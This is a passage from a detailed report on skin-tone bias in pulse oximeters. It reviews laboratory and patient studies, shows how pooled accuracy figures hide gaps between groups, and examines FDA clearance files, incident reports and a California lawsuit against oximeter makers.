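Independent data on another Masimo product conflict with the company's result. In the test of 11 fingertip oximeters, Leeb and colleagues found that Masimo's MightySat had good overall accuracy, but at saturations of 70–80% it read 0.3 points too high on the lightest skin and 4.0 points too high on the darkest. The second figure comes from only 16 readings, and the MightySat is a consumer device with a different sensor from the one in the company's study. Masimo's result may well hold for the sensor it tested but not for others sold under the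 same brand.

Masimo attributes its result partly to calibrating on nearly equal numbers of dark-skinned and light-skinned people. Benner and colleagues' reasoning, described in the first section, implies that a mixed calibration group should divide the error between the two groups without closing the gap. If the gap really is close to zero, the optics or the signal processing must also be helping.

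*Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* also found very little bias. It pooled more than 10,000 data points from nine studies of one device. The only significant difference in bias between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations of 70–80%. If some devices can do this well, a strict limit on the gap would require something that is already possible.

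### Thirty-four oximeters under four sets of rules

In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, Hughes and colleagues tested many more devices. They put 34 oximeters on groups of at least 24 healthy volunteers, a quarter or more of whom had dark skin, and then judged the same measurements by old and new rules. These are the results for groups of 24:

| Rules | What the device had to meet | Devices that passed, of 34 |
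|---|---|---|
| ISO standard, 2017 edition | Arms of 4% or less | 28 |
| FDA guidance, 2013 | Arms of 3% or less | 22 |
| ISO standard, as expected | Limits on Arms and on differential bias | 21 |
| FDA guidance, as expected | The criteria FDA had indicated so far | 1 |

The groups behind the last row were far smaller than the 150 participants in FDA's 2025 draft. With 24 people, even a device with no gap can rarely meet the draft's requirement for statistical confidence, so the row does not mean that 33 of the devices are unsafe on dark skin. Nobody has yet published how many of the 34 would pass with 150 people.

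Eleven of the 34 oximeters had a more positive bias on dark skin than on light skin across the whole saturation range from 70% to 100%. This supports the manufacturers who say the problem is not universal. The remaining 23 may still have a gap, because a real difference of about one percentage point can go unnoticed in a group with six dark-skinned volunteers.

The researchers also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the analysis many times with a random selection of volunteers each time. Eighteen of the 34 devices could either pass or fail depending on which volunteers were selected, so their results in a small study were partly a matter of luck. A manufacturer whose device failed could recruit another 24 people and hope to pass.

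### What hospital records can show

Jubran and Tobin reported in 1990 that, among patients on ventilators, large oximeter errors were more common in Black patients than in White patients. Al-Halawani and colleagues list the 1990 paper among the early work that raised concerns about skin pigmentation. The subject drew far more attention thirty years later, when Sjoding and colleagues published the letter that preceded the FDA's 2021 warning.

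Sjoding and colleagues searched existing hospital records rather than recruiting participants, and found nearly 50,000 pairs of oximeter readings and blood results taken close together. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) reports the main result, which was that the rate of occult hypoxaemia was 11.4% for Black patients and 3.4% for White patients.

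Later studies found a smaller difference. Parr and colleagues combined 15 studies, including the 2020 letter, with 732,505 pairs of readings from 207,464 patients. Occult hypoxaemia was 1.67 times as common among Black patients as among White patients, or 2.31 times as common when they counted pairs instead of patients. For patients in other minority groups combined, the ratio was 1.39. The direction of the difference was consistent, but the rates varied widely. For a similar future study, the model predicted a rate among Black patients anywhere from 1% to 52%.

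Parr and colleagues rated all of these studies as having a moderate risk of bias. One reason is that the reading and the blood sample could be up to 10 minutes apart, and a patient's oxygen can change substantially in that time, for instance when a nurse turns up the supply. For all patients, mismatched pairs make occult hypoxaemia look more common than it is, so timing could explain the difference between Black and White patients only if one group's oxygen was less stable or staff recorded it differently.

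Race is also a poor stand-in for skin tone. In Masimo's laboratory study, volunteers who identified as Black ranged from 4 to 9 on the pigment scale, and White volunteers from 1 to 4. A study that sorts people by race therefore mixes medium skin with very dark skin, which can make the optical effect look smaller than it is. It may also pick up differences unrelated to light, which can make the effect look larger. These include which hospital a patient went to and which oximeter the hospital had bought, and the records often do not name the device.

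Studies of patients can also be skewed because only some patients have a blood test, which doctors order when they are worried. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients with the same oximeter reading, the Black patients who do get tested may be sicker on average, and the oximeter would then appear to miss more hypoxaemia in them. A study of what doctors do after they see a reading gives some evidence that this happens.

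### From a wrong reading to delayed treatment

*Clinician behavior when skin tone affects test results* (Alsan, Einav and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.5 million visits to the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Staff there routinely take an oximeter reading from every patient on arrival, so the sample did not depend on a doctor's decision to order a blood test. Black patients received less follow-up care than White patients with the same reading. If doctors had allowed for the device's error, Black patients would have received more, because a Black patient with a reading of 93% is more likely to be short of oxygen than a White patient with the same reading.

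All of these visits took place before FDA's warning, so doctors may behave differently now. An accurate oximeter would correct the reading, but it would not by itself remove a difference in how doctors treat two patients with identical readings.

Fawzy and colleagues linked oximeter errors to treatment more directly in patients with Covid-19. In 2022 they compared readings with blood results in 1,216 people and studied the treatment of 6,673, and in 2023 they studied 24,504 hospital patients. According to Parr and colleagues, such research connected differences in how oximeters performed in Black and White patients with differences in who received extra oxygen and drugs such as dexamethasone and remdesivir. An oximeter reading could determine whether a patient qualified for those treatments, so even a small error near the threshold could change the care a patient received.

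The evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Only four of the 15 studies in the review looked at clinical outcomes for patients of different races with undetected hypoxaemia. Parr and colleagues write that Black patients "may" fare worse in getting treatment, and they use "may" only for findings of low certainty. None of the 15 studies covered outpatients, even though millions of people used oximeters at home during the pandemic.

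### Patients whose skin tone researchers measured

A prospective study, in which researchers collect new data to a plan, can avoid many of the problems with hospital records. The largest covered here is EXAKT, which the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public funder, commissioned after the English health service raised concerns about inaccurate oximeters. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* reports its results. Between June 2022 and August 2024, staff in 24 English intensive-care units tested five models of home oximeter on 903 patients on ventilators. They put two devices on the same hand, recorded the readings and immediately drew blood, which produced 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements. They measured the skin colour of the back of the hand four times with an instrument, and deliberately recruited more people with darker skin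 than a typical unit would have.

At any given SaO2, the five models read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on a typical dark-skinned patient than on a typical light-skinned one. These small differences had a large effect on diagnosis. Among patients whose SaO2 was 92% or lower, readings above 94% were 2.3 to 7.1 times as common with dark skin as with light skin. The health service's advice did not tell home users to seek help when their reading was above 94%.

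The worst model missed an estimated 62% of such cases on dark skin and 27% on light skin. Because it missed so many cases in both groups, its ratio of 2.3 was the lowest of the five. A regulator who compared devices only by that ratio would have ranked it as the fairest. The choice of model mattered as much as skin tone. The best model missed about 8% of cases on dark skin, far fewer than the 27% that the worst model missed on light skin.

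Arms showed no consistent pattern across skin tones because it was mostly random scatter, which hid the small shift in the average. Readings on dark skin were also not always less accurate. All five models read too low at high saturation, where the upward shift on dark skin brought readings closer to the truth, and too high at low saturation, where the shift added to the existing error.

EXAKT tested oximeters meant for home use on intensive-care patients, who tend to have worse circulation than people at home, so the errors may be smaller in ordinary use. It did not test the hospital monitors that guided the patients' treatment. Only 95 of the 5,656 blood samples had an SaO2 below 88%, too few for a precise estimate of occult hypoxaemia.

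EquiOx, a study of 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco by Carolyn Hendrickson and colleagues, found a different average error but a skin-tone difference in the same direction. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), the median reading was 1.7 points too low, and it was too low in every skin-tone group. After adjustment for other factors, readings were half a point higher on dark skin than on light skin. One reading in five was above the paired blood value, and these readings were more likely to come from patients with dark skin, low body temperature or weak blood flow. The link with weak blood flow fits the laboratory finding.

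An oximeter can pass a properly conducted laboratory test and still be less accurate at the bedside. In EquiOx, Arms was 3.9%, above FDA's usual limit of 3%. Hendrickson told ACC that oximeters "have a lot more uncertainty" in critically ill patients than in the healthy people in validation studies. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, a Brazilian study, reported an Arms above 3% for two of the three oximeters tested on 100 patients.

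Some patient studies have found no effect of skin tone. Pilcher and colleagues (2020) recruited 400 inpatients and outpatients at hospitals in Australia and New Zealand and concluded that skin tone did not affect accuracy. Ebmeier and colleagues (2018) studied 394 intensive-care patients and found a greater bias on darker skin. EXAKT's researchers describe the two results as conflicting and note that both teams judged skin tone subjectively. Differences between the patients may also explain part of the conflict, because outpatients usually have higher oxygen saturation than people in intensive care, and the laboratory studies found the smallest gaps between skin tones at high saturation.

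Masimo has also begun a patient study called INSPIRE. Sleep Review reports that a first analysis of 50 critically ill patients found an Arms of 1.47% and no cases of occult hypoxaemia. The accuracy is impressive for patients this sick. The absence of occult hypoxaemia is less informative, because few intensive-care blood samples fall below 88% (fewer than two in a hundred at the rate in EXAKT). The main trial, with 502 patients, should be a much better test. It also measures skin tone with an instrument, according to Medical Economics (2025).

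### Sleep apnoea and the size of a drop

A study from autumn 2026 tested the effect of the bias without blood samples. People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too shallowly at night. Sleep clinics often count such an event only if the oximeter reading falls by a set amount, commonly 4 points. The diagnosis therefore depends more on the size of a drop than on any single reading.

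If an oximeter reads too high by a larger margin as oxygen falls, it will make each drop look smaller. Suppose a patient's true saturation falls 4.5 points, from 94% to 89.5%. If the device reads 0.4 points too high at the start and 1.0 point too high at the bottom, it will show a drop of 3.9 points, from 94.4% to 90.5%, and the clinic will not count the event.

Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues compared oxygen-based scoring with measurements of airflow and heart rate in two large American groups. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), the share of breathing events that met the 4-point criterion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. Scoring by heart rate produced no comparable difference. The heart-rate measure was also linked to later heart disease or death in Black participants,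 while the oxygen-based measures had no significant link.

The near-identical result in two separate groups makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the researchers compared people by race, and without blood samples they could not check how far oxygen had fallen. Black participants may really have lost less oxygen per event. MDedge reported an earlier analysis of 1,955 people from one of the groups, in which Black participants had slightly higher readings while awake, though the difference was not significant. A higher starting level could make the later drops smaller, but the higher readings could themselves be oximeter error.

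## The statistics: how a pooled accuracy figure hides a group difference

A gap of one or two percentage points between skin tones barely changes Arms, the root-mean-square error pooled across all readings. The same arithmetic applies to any product that a regulator judges by one pooled score.

### Splitting Arms into its parts

Call the bias b, and write each error as b + d, where d is the distance of that error from the average. The squared error is then b² + 2bd + d². In the average over all readings the middle term disappears, because the d values add up to zero. This leaves the relation given in the first section:

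Arms² = bias² + SD²

The variance, SD², can itself be split in two. Some people's readings run consistently high or low (between-person variance), and each person's readings also scatter from one moment to the next (within-person variance). *SaO2 Dependency of Neonatal Pulse Oximetry Accuracy* (Gerstmann, Berg and colleagues, 2003) divided Arms into bias and these two variances, using 740 pairs of values from 42 newborns in intensive care. The method was therefore available ten years before FDA finalised its 2013 guidance.

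None of the three components is specific to skin tone. If a device reads higher on one group, most of the gap is counted as between-person variance, where it looks like ordinary variation among fingers.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Group A makes up 85% of the test subjects and group B 15%. On average, the device is right for group A and reads 2 points too high for group B, with the same spread in both.

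| | Bias | Spread (SD) | Mean squared error | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (85%) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Group B (15%) | +2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 |
| Everyone | +0.3 | 2.12 | 4.6 | 2.14 |

The pooled mean squared error is 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 8, or 4.6, and its square root is 2.14, so the device easily passes a limit of 3. A reviewer who saw only the bottom row would see a bias of 0.3 points and a spread just above 2, and could not tell that one group's readings were 2 points too high on average.

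Recruiting more people from group B raises the pooled figure, but even if every volunteer came from group B, the device would score 2.83 and still pass. The next table shows how large group B's bias could become before the device failed, if the spread stayed at 2 points and group A's bias stayed at zero.

| Share of volunteers from group B | Largest bias that passes an Arms limit of 3 | Largest bias that passes an Arms limit of 4 |
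|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.8 points | 8.9 points |
| 25% | 4.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 50% | 3.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 100% | 2.2 points | 3.5 points |

The 2022 panel wanted a lower Arms limit, but Arms combines bias and spread into one figure, so a lower limit doesn't target bias specifically. A second device with no bias for anyone and a spread of 2.5 points would have an Arms of 2.5. A limit of 2.3 would fail this device and pass the first one, which reads 2 points too high on group B.

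Published data show the same pattern. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* (Shi et al., 2022) combined eight studies with 221 dark-skinned participants and found an average bias of 1.11 points and an SD of 1.52. The squares of these two figures add up to 3.54, and the square root of that sum gives an Arms of 1.88. Oximeters that read, on average, more than a point too high on dark skin would therefore pass by a wide margin.

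Arms can even rank the groups in the wrong order. Another meta-analysis, *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, reported the highest Arms for medium skin, at 4.71%, followed by dark skin at 4.15% and light skin at 3.96%. But bias was smallest for medium skin, at 0.27 points, and largest for dark skin, at 1.27 points.

### What two points do at an alarm line

Suppose a patient's SaO2 is 88% and staff respond when the oximeter shows 92% or less. They will miss the patient if the device reads more than 4 points too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a +4 error is two standard deviations above the average for group A but only one for group B. Staff would miss 2.3% of such patients in group A and 15.9% in group B, about seven times the rate. Group B makes up 15% of the patients but would account for 55% of the missed cases if low oxygen is equally common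 in both groups.

The ratio of seven depends on the spread. With a spread of 3 points, the ratio would fall to 2.8, but the device would miss more of both groups, 9.1% of group A and 25.2% of group B. The general pattern holds for the real patients in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, where small gaps in bias accompanied more than twice as many missed cases.

Premarket studies did not test for this kind of error. FDA staff told the 2022 panel that the standard analysis reported pooled Arms over the whole saturation range and did not examine accuracy at any threshold.

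### Why two subjects are too few

Calculating bias separately for each group would reveal the gap in the worked example, provided that the groups were large enough.

If people's average errors vary within each group with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier calculation for FDA's draft, the standard error of the difference between groups of 2 and 8 people is 1.5 × √(1/2 + 1/8), or about 1.2 points. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves the difference. A difference normally has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, here 2.3 points, to count as statistically significant. A study of this size would detect a real gap of 2 points only 39% of the time and a gap of 1 point about 13% of the time. Because the researchers also have to estimate the spread from the same ten people, the chance of detecting a 2-point gap is actually closer to a third.

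These results depend on the assumed spread in people's averages. If the spread were only 1 point, the study would detect the 2-point gap about 72% of the time. A manufacturer could calculate this rate for its own device, because the between-person variance is one of the figures FDA requested in 2013.

The 15% branch of the 2013 recommendation adds little, because it calls for a third darkly pigmented subject only once the pool reaches 14 (15% of 14 is 2.1). The median study in a sample of clearances that FDA reviewed had 12 subjects. Even a study with 3 darkly pigmented subjects out of 14 would reveal the 2-point gap only 53% of the time.

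A study needs far fewer people to detect a gap between two groups when the groups are equal in size. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* used nine dark-skinned and nine light-skinned volunteers, compared with six of each in ISO's 2025 draft. With a between-person spread of 1.5 points, increasing each group from six to nine raises the chance of detecting a 2-point gap from 64% to 81%. A study that kept to the 15% share of dark-skinned volunteers would need 34 people to reach the same 81%.

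All of this assumes that everyone in the dark-skinned group has dark skin. When Leeb and colleagues tested 11 fingertip oximeters, the volunteers for every device met FDA's 15% share if the researchers judged skin tone by eye, but those for nine devices fell short if they used an instrument and a cut-off of −30° on the ITA scale. If one of two "dark" volunteers has medium skin and the oximeter reads that person without bias, the expected difference between groups falls from 2 points to 1, and the chance of detecting it drops from 39% to 13%.

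### Why repeated readings do not help much

Two volunteers can supply about 40 pairs, but those pairs mainly measure the oximeter's accuracy on those two people and provide little evidence about dark-skinned people in general. FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024) explains that readings from the same person are correlated, which makes the standard error larger than it would be if every pair came from a different person.

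In the worked example, a total spread of 2 points means a variance of 4. If 2.25 of this is between people (1.5 squared), the other 1.75 is scatter within each person. Averaging 20 readings per person cuts the within-person part to 0.09 but leaves the between-person part at 2.25. Forty readings from two people are therefore about as informative as single readings from three or four people. Going from 20 readings per person to an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only from 1.21 points to 1.19.

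Treating the pairs as independent can also make an unbiased device look biased. With 40 pairs from one group and 160 from the other, the calculated standard error would be 0.35 points, less than a third of the correct value. An analyst who made this mistake would report a significant gap in 57% of studies of a device that had none.

### Failing to find a gap and showing that it is small

A regulator might pass a device if the study finds no statistically significant difference between the groups. This rule favors small studies, because they are less likely to detect a real gap. The regulator could instead require the manufacturer to show with 95% confidence that the gap is below a limit, as FDA's 2025 draft does. The table compares the two rules for a device with no gap and a device with a 2-point gap, using the draft's limit of 1.5 points and the same between-person spread of 1.5.

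| People in the two groups | "No significant difference": no gap | "No significant difference": 2-point gap | "Shown to be below 1.5": no gap | "Shown to be below 1.5": 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 95% pass | 61% pass | 0% pass | 0% pass |
| 6 and 6 | 95% pass | 36% pass | 0% pass | 0% pass |
| 9 and 9 | 95% pass | 19% pass | 13% pass | Under 1% pass |
| 38 and 38 | 95% pass | Under 1% pass | 98% pass | Under 1% pass |

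Under the "no significant difference" rule, a manufacturer with a biased device is most likely to pass if it runs the cheapest study. The rule also penalises a manufacturer who tests a good device thoroughly. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* reported that, in a large pooled dataset, bias over the whole saturation range was 0.20 points for dark skin and 0.12 for light. The 0.08-point difference has no practical importance but was statistically significant (p = 0.037).

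A device tested on groups of six can never pass the stricter rule in this example, because the margin of uncertainty alone is 1.7 points. The rule also fails some devices whose true gap is within the limit. With 38 people per group, a device with a true gap of 1 point would pass only 31% of the time, and its manufacturer would need about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. A device also has to meet all three of the draft's criteria (overall Arms, the gap between Monk bands and the gap by ITA). If the three results were independent, a device with an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, the recommended minimum, would meet all three only 51% of the time. The actual chance should be higher, because the two skin-tone criteria largely measure the same thing.

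FDA's earlier proposal, which used only the estimated gap, falls between these two rules. With groups of six and nine, as in FDA's 2023 example, a device with a 2-point gap would pass 26% of the time, and a device with no gap would fail 6% of the time. Manufacturers could run much smaller studies, but passing would be weaker evidence that a device's gap is small.

### Comparing like with like

Separate group results can also suggest a gap that the device did not cause. One reason is regression to the mean. When two imperfect measurements are compared, an unusually low value on one tends to come with a less extreme value on the other. FDA demonstrated this to the 2022 panel by randomly swapping the SpO2 and SaO2 labels in a set of readings. After the swap, neither measurement could be systematically higher, but the fitted line still paired an "SaO2" of 88% with an "SpO2" of about 90.1%. If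 one group of patients has lower oxygen than another, its readings will therefore look more inflated even on an unbiased device. FDA's remedy is to compare the groups at the same SaO2.

Another problem is that the measured rate of missed cases can depend on how common low oxygen is in each group. Some studies define the rate of occult hypoxaemia as the share of patients with acceptable readings whose blood oxygen is low. In data on premature babies that FDA analysed, this rate was 11.8% for Black infants and 10.2% for White infants, although the oximeters detected a slightly larger share of the low values in Black infants (39.7% against 38.2%). The rate was higher for Black infants because low oxygen was more common among them, at 15.3% of measurements against 12.5%. If low oxygen had made up 12.5% of measurements in both groups, the rate for Black infants would have been 9.6%, below the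 rate for White infants.

This example shows that a rule on group results has to specify which result to report. Researchers running a desaturation study can avoid much of this problem by collecting similar numbers of readings at each oxygen level from every group. The example does not show that oximeters are unbiased, since detection was poor in both groups and other studies have found a gap at the same SaO2.

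### What each part of a coverage requirement can do alone

The arithmetic suggests the following order for the five parts, from the most useful on its own to the least:

1. **The permitted gap**, provided that the manufacturer has to show with confidence that the device is below it. The manufacturer cannot do this without calculating group results and recruiting enough people, so this one part brings in two of the others. If the rule asks only for "no significant difference", it loses this advantage and rewards small studies.
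2. **Group results.** A reviewer who sees a bias of +2 for group B can ask for more data, even if the group is too small to settle the matter.
3. **The number of people from each group.** Raising group B from 15% to half of the volunteers moves pooled Arms from 2.14 to 2.45, which is still a pass. The extra people become valuable once somebody compares the groups.
4. **Which groups the test includes.** Adding group B at a 15% share to a test that had left it out moves pooled Arms from 2.00 to 2.14.
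5. **How the tester decides who belongs.** An accurate measure of skin tone does not change a pooled score at all. In a comparison between groups, though, a poor one can halve the apparent gap.

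## The clearance files: why approvals did not catch the bias

FDA cleared 420 submissions for prescription oximeters between 2000 and 2020, and the files help to distinguish between several possible explanations for the missed bias, more than one of which could be true. Manufacturers may have tested too few dark-skinned people, or nobody may have looked at those people's results separately. The accuracy measure, Arms, may have been the wrong pass mark. FDA may have failed to enforce its own advice, or to follow up once devices were on sale. People may also have known about the problem and not acted on it.

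Each clearance involves a full submission to FDA, which contains the study data, and a short public summary. Outside researchers mostly have to work from the summaries.

### What the public summaries mention

In a research letter in *JAMA* in December 2024, Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues studied the summaries. They retrieved 767 from an FDA database and searched them for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, according to Technology Networks' *Pulse Oximeters Rarely Tested On Diverse Subjects*.

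| Period | Summaries | With at least one of the terms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012, before the guidance | 412 | 17 | 4.1% |
| 2013–2015, around the guidance | 87 | 12 | 13.8% |
| 2016–2024, after the guidance | 268 | 67 | 25.0% |

The share rose sixfold, so the 2013 guidance probably had some effect. But the last period includes about four years after the December 2020 letter on Black patients, and a comparison of three broad periods cannot separate the effect of the guidance from that of the publicity around the letter.

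A word search finds only what manufacturers chose to mention. A manufacturer could have tested dark-skinned volunteers and left them out of the summary, and a study that was mentioned could still be poor. The summaries that contained a search term often described volunteers only as "dark" or "light", or only by ethnic or racial background. Healthcare Dive quotes the letter on "seeming confusion about concepts of skin tone, race and ethnicity, and national origin". Ferryman reasonably took the results as a sign of the limits of voluntary guidance, but one cannot tell from the summaries how many manufacturers ignored the guidance.

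### What FDA found in the full submissions

FDA had already examined some full submissions for its 2022 panel. Staff sampled 84 of the 420 (34 from before the March 2013 guidance and 50 from after it). They set aside 40, mostly because the manufacturer had not needed to supply new clinical data, and read the other 44.

| | Before the guidance (22 submissions) | After the guidance (22 submissions) |
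|---|---|---|
| Median number of volunteers | 12 | 12 |
| Gave skin categories | 11 | 21 |
| Included the data for each volunteer | 12 | 21 |
| Plotted the errors against oxygen level | 8 | 22 |
| Label warned about darker skin | 2 | 6 |
| Label warned about nail polish or artificial nails | 15 | 17 |

After 2013, 95% of the submissions that FDA read gave skin categories, while only 25% of the public summaries mentioned skin or race. Much of the difference comes from the submissions FDA set aside. Of the 50 post-2013 submissions in its sample, 22 had no new clinical data and therefore no volunteers to describe. The 21 submissions with skin categories are 42% of all 50, which is much closer to 25%. The rest of the gap could come from manufacturers who ran a test but did not describe it in the summary, although the two studies also cover different years.

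A lack of dark-skinned volunteers may explain why approvals missed the bias before 2013, when half of the submissions gave no skin categories. This explanation is weaker for later years, but FDA did not publish how many dark-skinned people each study included. Of the 22 later submissions, 20 used informal labels such as light, medium and dark, so some of the "dark" volunteers may have had medium skin. It was possible to recruit dark-skinned volunteers. *Validation of a Smart Ring Oximeter in Individuals With Dark Skin Pigment* notes that Hewlett-Packard validated the first widely used oximeter, a forerunner of the pulse oximeter, on a large number of Black patients.

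The later files better fit the explanation that nobody separated the results by skin tone. FDA had data on each volunteer in 21 of the 22 submissions. Suppose each study had two dark-skinned volunteers and ten others, and people's average errors varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the previous section. One such study would detect a 1-point gap about 14% of the time, while averaging the gap over all 22 studies would detect it 98% of the time. The second figure would be lower if the same volunteers took part in several studies or if laboratories disagreed about who counted as dark-skinned, and the average would not identify the devices at fault. Still, it would have provided a strong warning without requiring new volunteers. FDA's published review counts the submissions that described volunteers' skin but does not report how accurate the devices were on each skin tone.

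Stricter enforcement of the 2013 guidance would probably have changed little, because a small study with a pooled Arms could comply fully and still miss a gap of 2 points. It is also hard to test whether weak enforcement was to blame, because nobody has published a count of the studies that met the minimum of two darkly pigmented volunteers.

FDA gave a more favourable account in its 2022 paper, writing that it "has long required" data on people with different skin pigmentation and crediting the 2013 guidance with better reporting. The sample supports this for the years after 2013, but only partly for the years before. FDA also noted that it had never cleared an oximeter for diagnosing hypoxaemia. It cleared them all as general tools for measuring oxygen saturation, although doctors routinely use them to detect dangerously low oxygen. That may help explain why the premarket analysis focused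 on average accuracy rather than on how many patients a device would miss near a treatment threshold.

### Old test data behind new products

In FDA's sample, 10 of the 34 earlier submissions (29%) and 22 of the 50 later ones (44%) needed no new clinical data. With samples this small, the rise could be due to chance. Some of these manufacturers had made a well-defined change to their own device. Others relied on data from the predicate because the change did not affect the oximetry. The 2013 guidance allowed similar reuse for monitors built around another firm's cleared oximeter.

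Comparing a new device with its predicate can preserve an error even when the manufacturer runs a new study. If both devices read 2 points too high on dark skin, a reviewer who looks only for differences between them will find none.

A Nellcor clearance is one example of such a chain. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA's files, lists three earlier Nellcor oximeters as the new device's predicates. Judging by the file numbers, the predicates date from 2012 and 2013 and the new submission from 2014. According to an automated overview by Innolitics, the summary for an older Nellcor model, the N-595, states that the company ran clinical tests but gives no results. Outsiders cannot tell from such documents whether the devices share a calibration curve, or how many dark-skinned people took part in testing at any point in the chain.

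The files therefore show that reuse was common, but not that any particular biased device inherited its error. Reuse helps explain how a bias could persist once a study had missed it. However, most submissions in FDA's sample included new clinical data, and those studies did not expose the problem either.

### Wellness oximeters

Many oximeters have no clearance file, because FDA does not usually review those sold for general wellness, sport or flying. Until November 2022 it had cleared no over-the-counter oximeters for medical use. Most consumer oximeters available in the United States have no clearance, according to *Validation of a Smart Ring Oximeter in Individuals With Dark Skin Pigment*, and their validation data are generally not public. Buyers used them for medical purposes anyway, especially during the pandemic.

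This gap matters for people at home, but it cannot explain the bias in hospitals. FDA's review of the research found that all the studies based on hospital records involved hospital-grade oximeters. Clearance did not guarantee accuracy in cheap devices either. Leeb and colleagues tested 11 fingertip models, and two of the four with clearance had an Arms above 3%, as did three of the seven without it. These numbers are too small to rank the two groups, but there is no sign in them that closing the wellness route would have been enough.

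### Why incident reports revealed almost nothing

Manufacturers and hospitals must tell FDA about certain injuries, deaths and malfunctions involving medical devices. For its 2024 panel, FDA searched for reports on prescription oximeters from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 12,248. Staff then read the 681 that contained the word "skin" or concerned a death. Of these, 101 possibly involved an inaccurate reading. Three of the 101 mentioned that the patient was African American, and three others mentioned skin colour (dark, light brown and light). In 85 of the 101, staff could not work out why the reading might have been wrong.

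The search was narrow. Malfunctions made up 11,210 of the reports, and staff would have read one about a false reading only if it contained the word "skin". A wider search might have found more inaccurate readings, but probably few that anyone had linked to pigmentation.

To report the bias, a nurse would first have to know that a reading was wrong. If the screen shows 94% and the patient's SaO2 is 89%, nothing looks wrong until someone tests arterial blood. Even then, a single mismatch could come from a loose clip or cold fingers. The pattern appears only when someone compares many patients, and the reports seldom recorded race or skin colour.

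Visible faults are easier to trace in the reports. Reports peaked at 2,086 in 2015, the year of two recalls. Covidien, now part of Medtronic, recalled more than 317,000 units because parts of the display could be missing. Masimo recalled 3,476 because incompatible sensors might give wrong readings or none. In 16 of the 101 reports about possible inaccuracy, the oximeter kept showing a reading after the patient had died. By contrast, a device that reads 2 points too high on dark skin can be working as designed and within its stated accuracy.

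FDA does not use the reports to measure how common a problem is, because many incidents go unreported and nobody knows how often people used the devices. The small number of complaints about skin colour therefore does not suggest that the error was rare, but it is fairly good evidence that a regulator who waits for complaints will not find this kind of error.

### Published evidence and the duty to retest

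The bias was known, as researchers had published warnings from 1990 to 2007. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises a *JAMA Network* article by Michael Lipnick and colleagues on the FDA's new draft guidance. Lipnick and colleagues date the first reports of the problem to nearly 40 years ago.

The labels are more direct evidence of what manufacturers knew. Before the 2013 guidance, 2 of the 22 labels in FDA's sample listed darker skin as something that may affect accuracy. Afterwards, 6 of 22 did, though warnings about nail polish were still almost three times as common as warnings about skin. Some manufacturers had therefore acknowledged in writing that skin tone could matter, and FDA had those warnings in its files.

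Neither the research, the warnings on labels, nor FDA's safety communication of February 2021 required anyone to run a new test. A manufacturer has to file again only after a significant change to the device, not after a journal article about it.

The explanation that known evidence went unused is therefore well supported, but it does not prove bad faith. The gaps found in the early laboratory studies may have looked harmless, and the 2013 guidance was a weak attempt to respond.

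Manufacturers reply that they met the rules of the day and that some of their devices have little or no bias. Medtronic's *Shining a light on pulse oximetry* cites independent testing by the Open Oximetry project, in which every Nellcor system passed a preliminary validation for all skin tones. According to a note on the same page, the validation was based on the 2013 guidance and the 2017 ISO standard, and results from healthy volunteers may not hold for patients. Masimo's laboratory studies and *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* also found little or no bias in the devices they covered. The manufacturers' case is stronger as a rebuttal to the claim that every oximeter is badly biased than as a defence of the approval process, because a biased device could also have met those rules.

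### The lawsuit in California

On 13 November 2023, Roots Community Health Center (2023), an Oakland clinic, announced that it had sued makers and sellers of oximeters in Alameda County Superior Court. It asked the court to halt further sales or make the companies warn buyers, neither of which FDA had required. Oza (2024) reported in *Nature* that the suit was the first against the devices' manufacturers.

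The defendants in Roots Community Health Center's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) include the hospital suppliers Masimo, Medtronic and GE HealthCare, makers of cheaper devices such as Contec, and the pharmacy chains CVS and Walgreens. The suit therefore covered both the hospital market, where FDA had cleared the disputed products, and the consumer market, where it reviews few products.

Medtronic settled in October 2024. It agreed to give its hospital customers in California labels and brochures about possible false readings on darker skin, according to Roots Community Health. Three companies that sell to consumers, Veridian Healthcare, Gurin Products and Zewa, had also settled, and the case continued against others. MedTech Dive reported that the parties did not disclose the full terms.

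The settlement did not establish whether the oximeters were defective or whether FDA clearance protects a manufacturer from such a claim. The practical gain was also modest, because nurses can learn from a brochure that a reading may be too high, but not by how much unless it includes group results for that model. In the terms that Roots made public, Medtronic did not agree to retest its oximeters or stop selling them.

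### Oximeters cleared in 2026

Two large manufacturers announced new clearances in the summer of 2026 and advertised consistent accuracy across skin tones. FDA's public files support parts of these claims but leave out the figures needed to check the rest.

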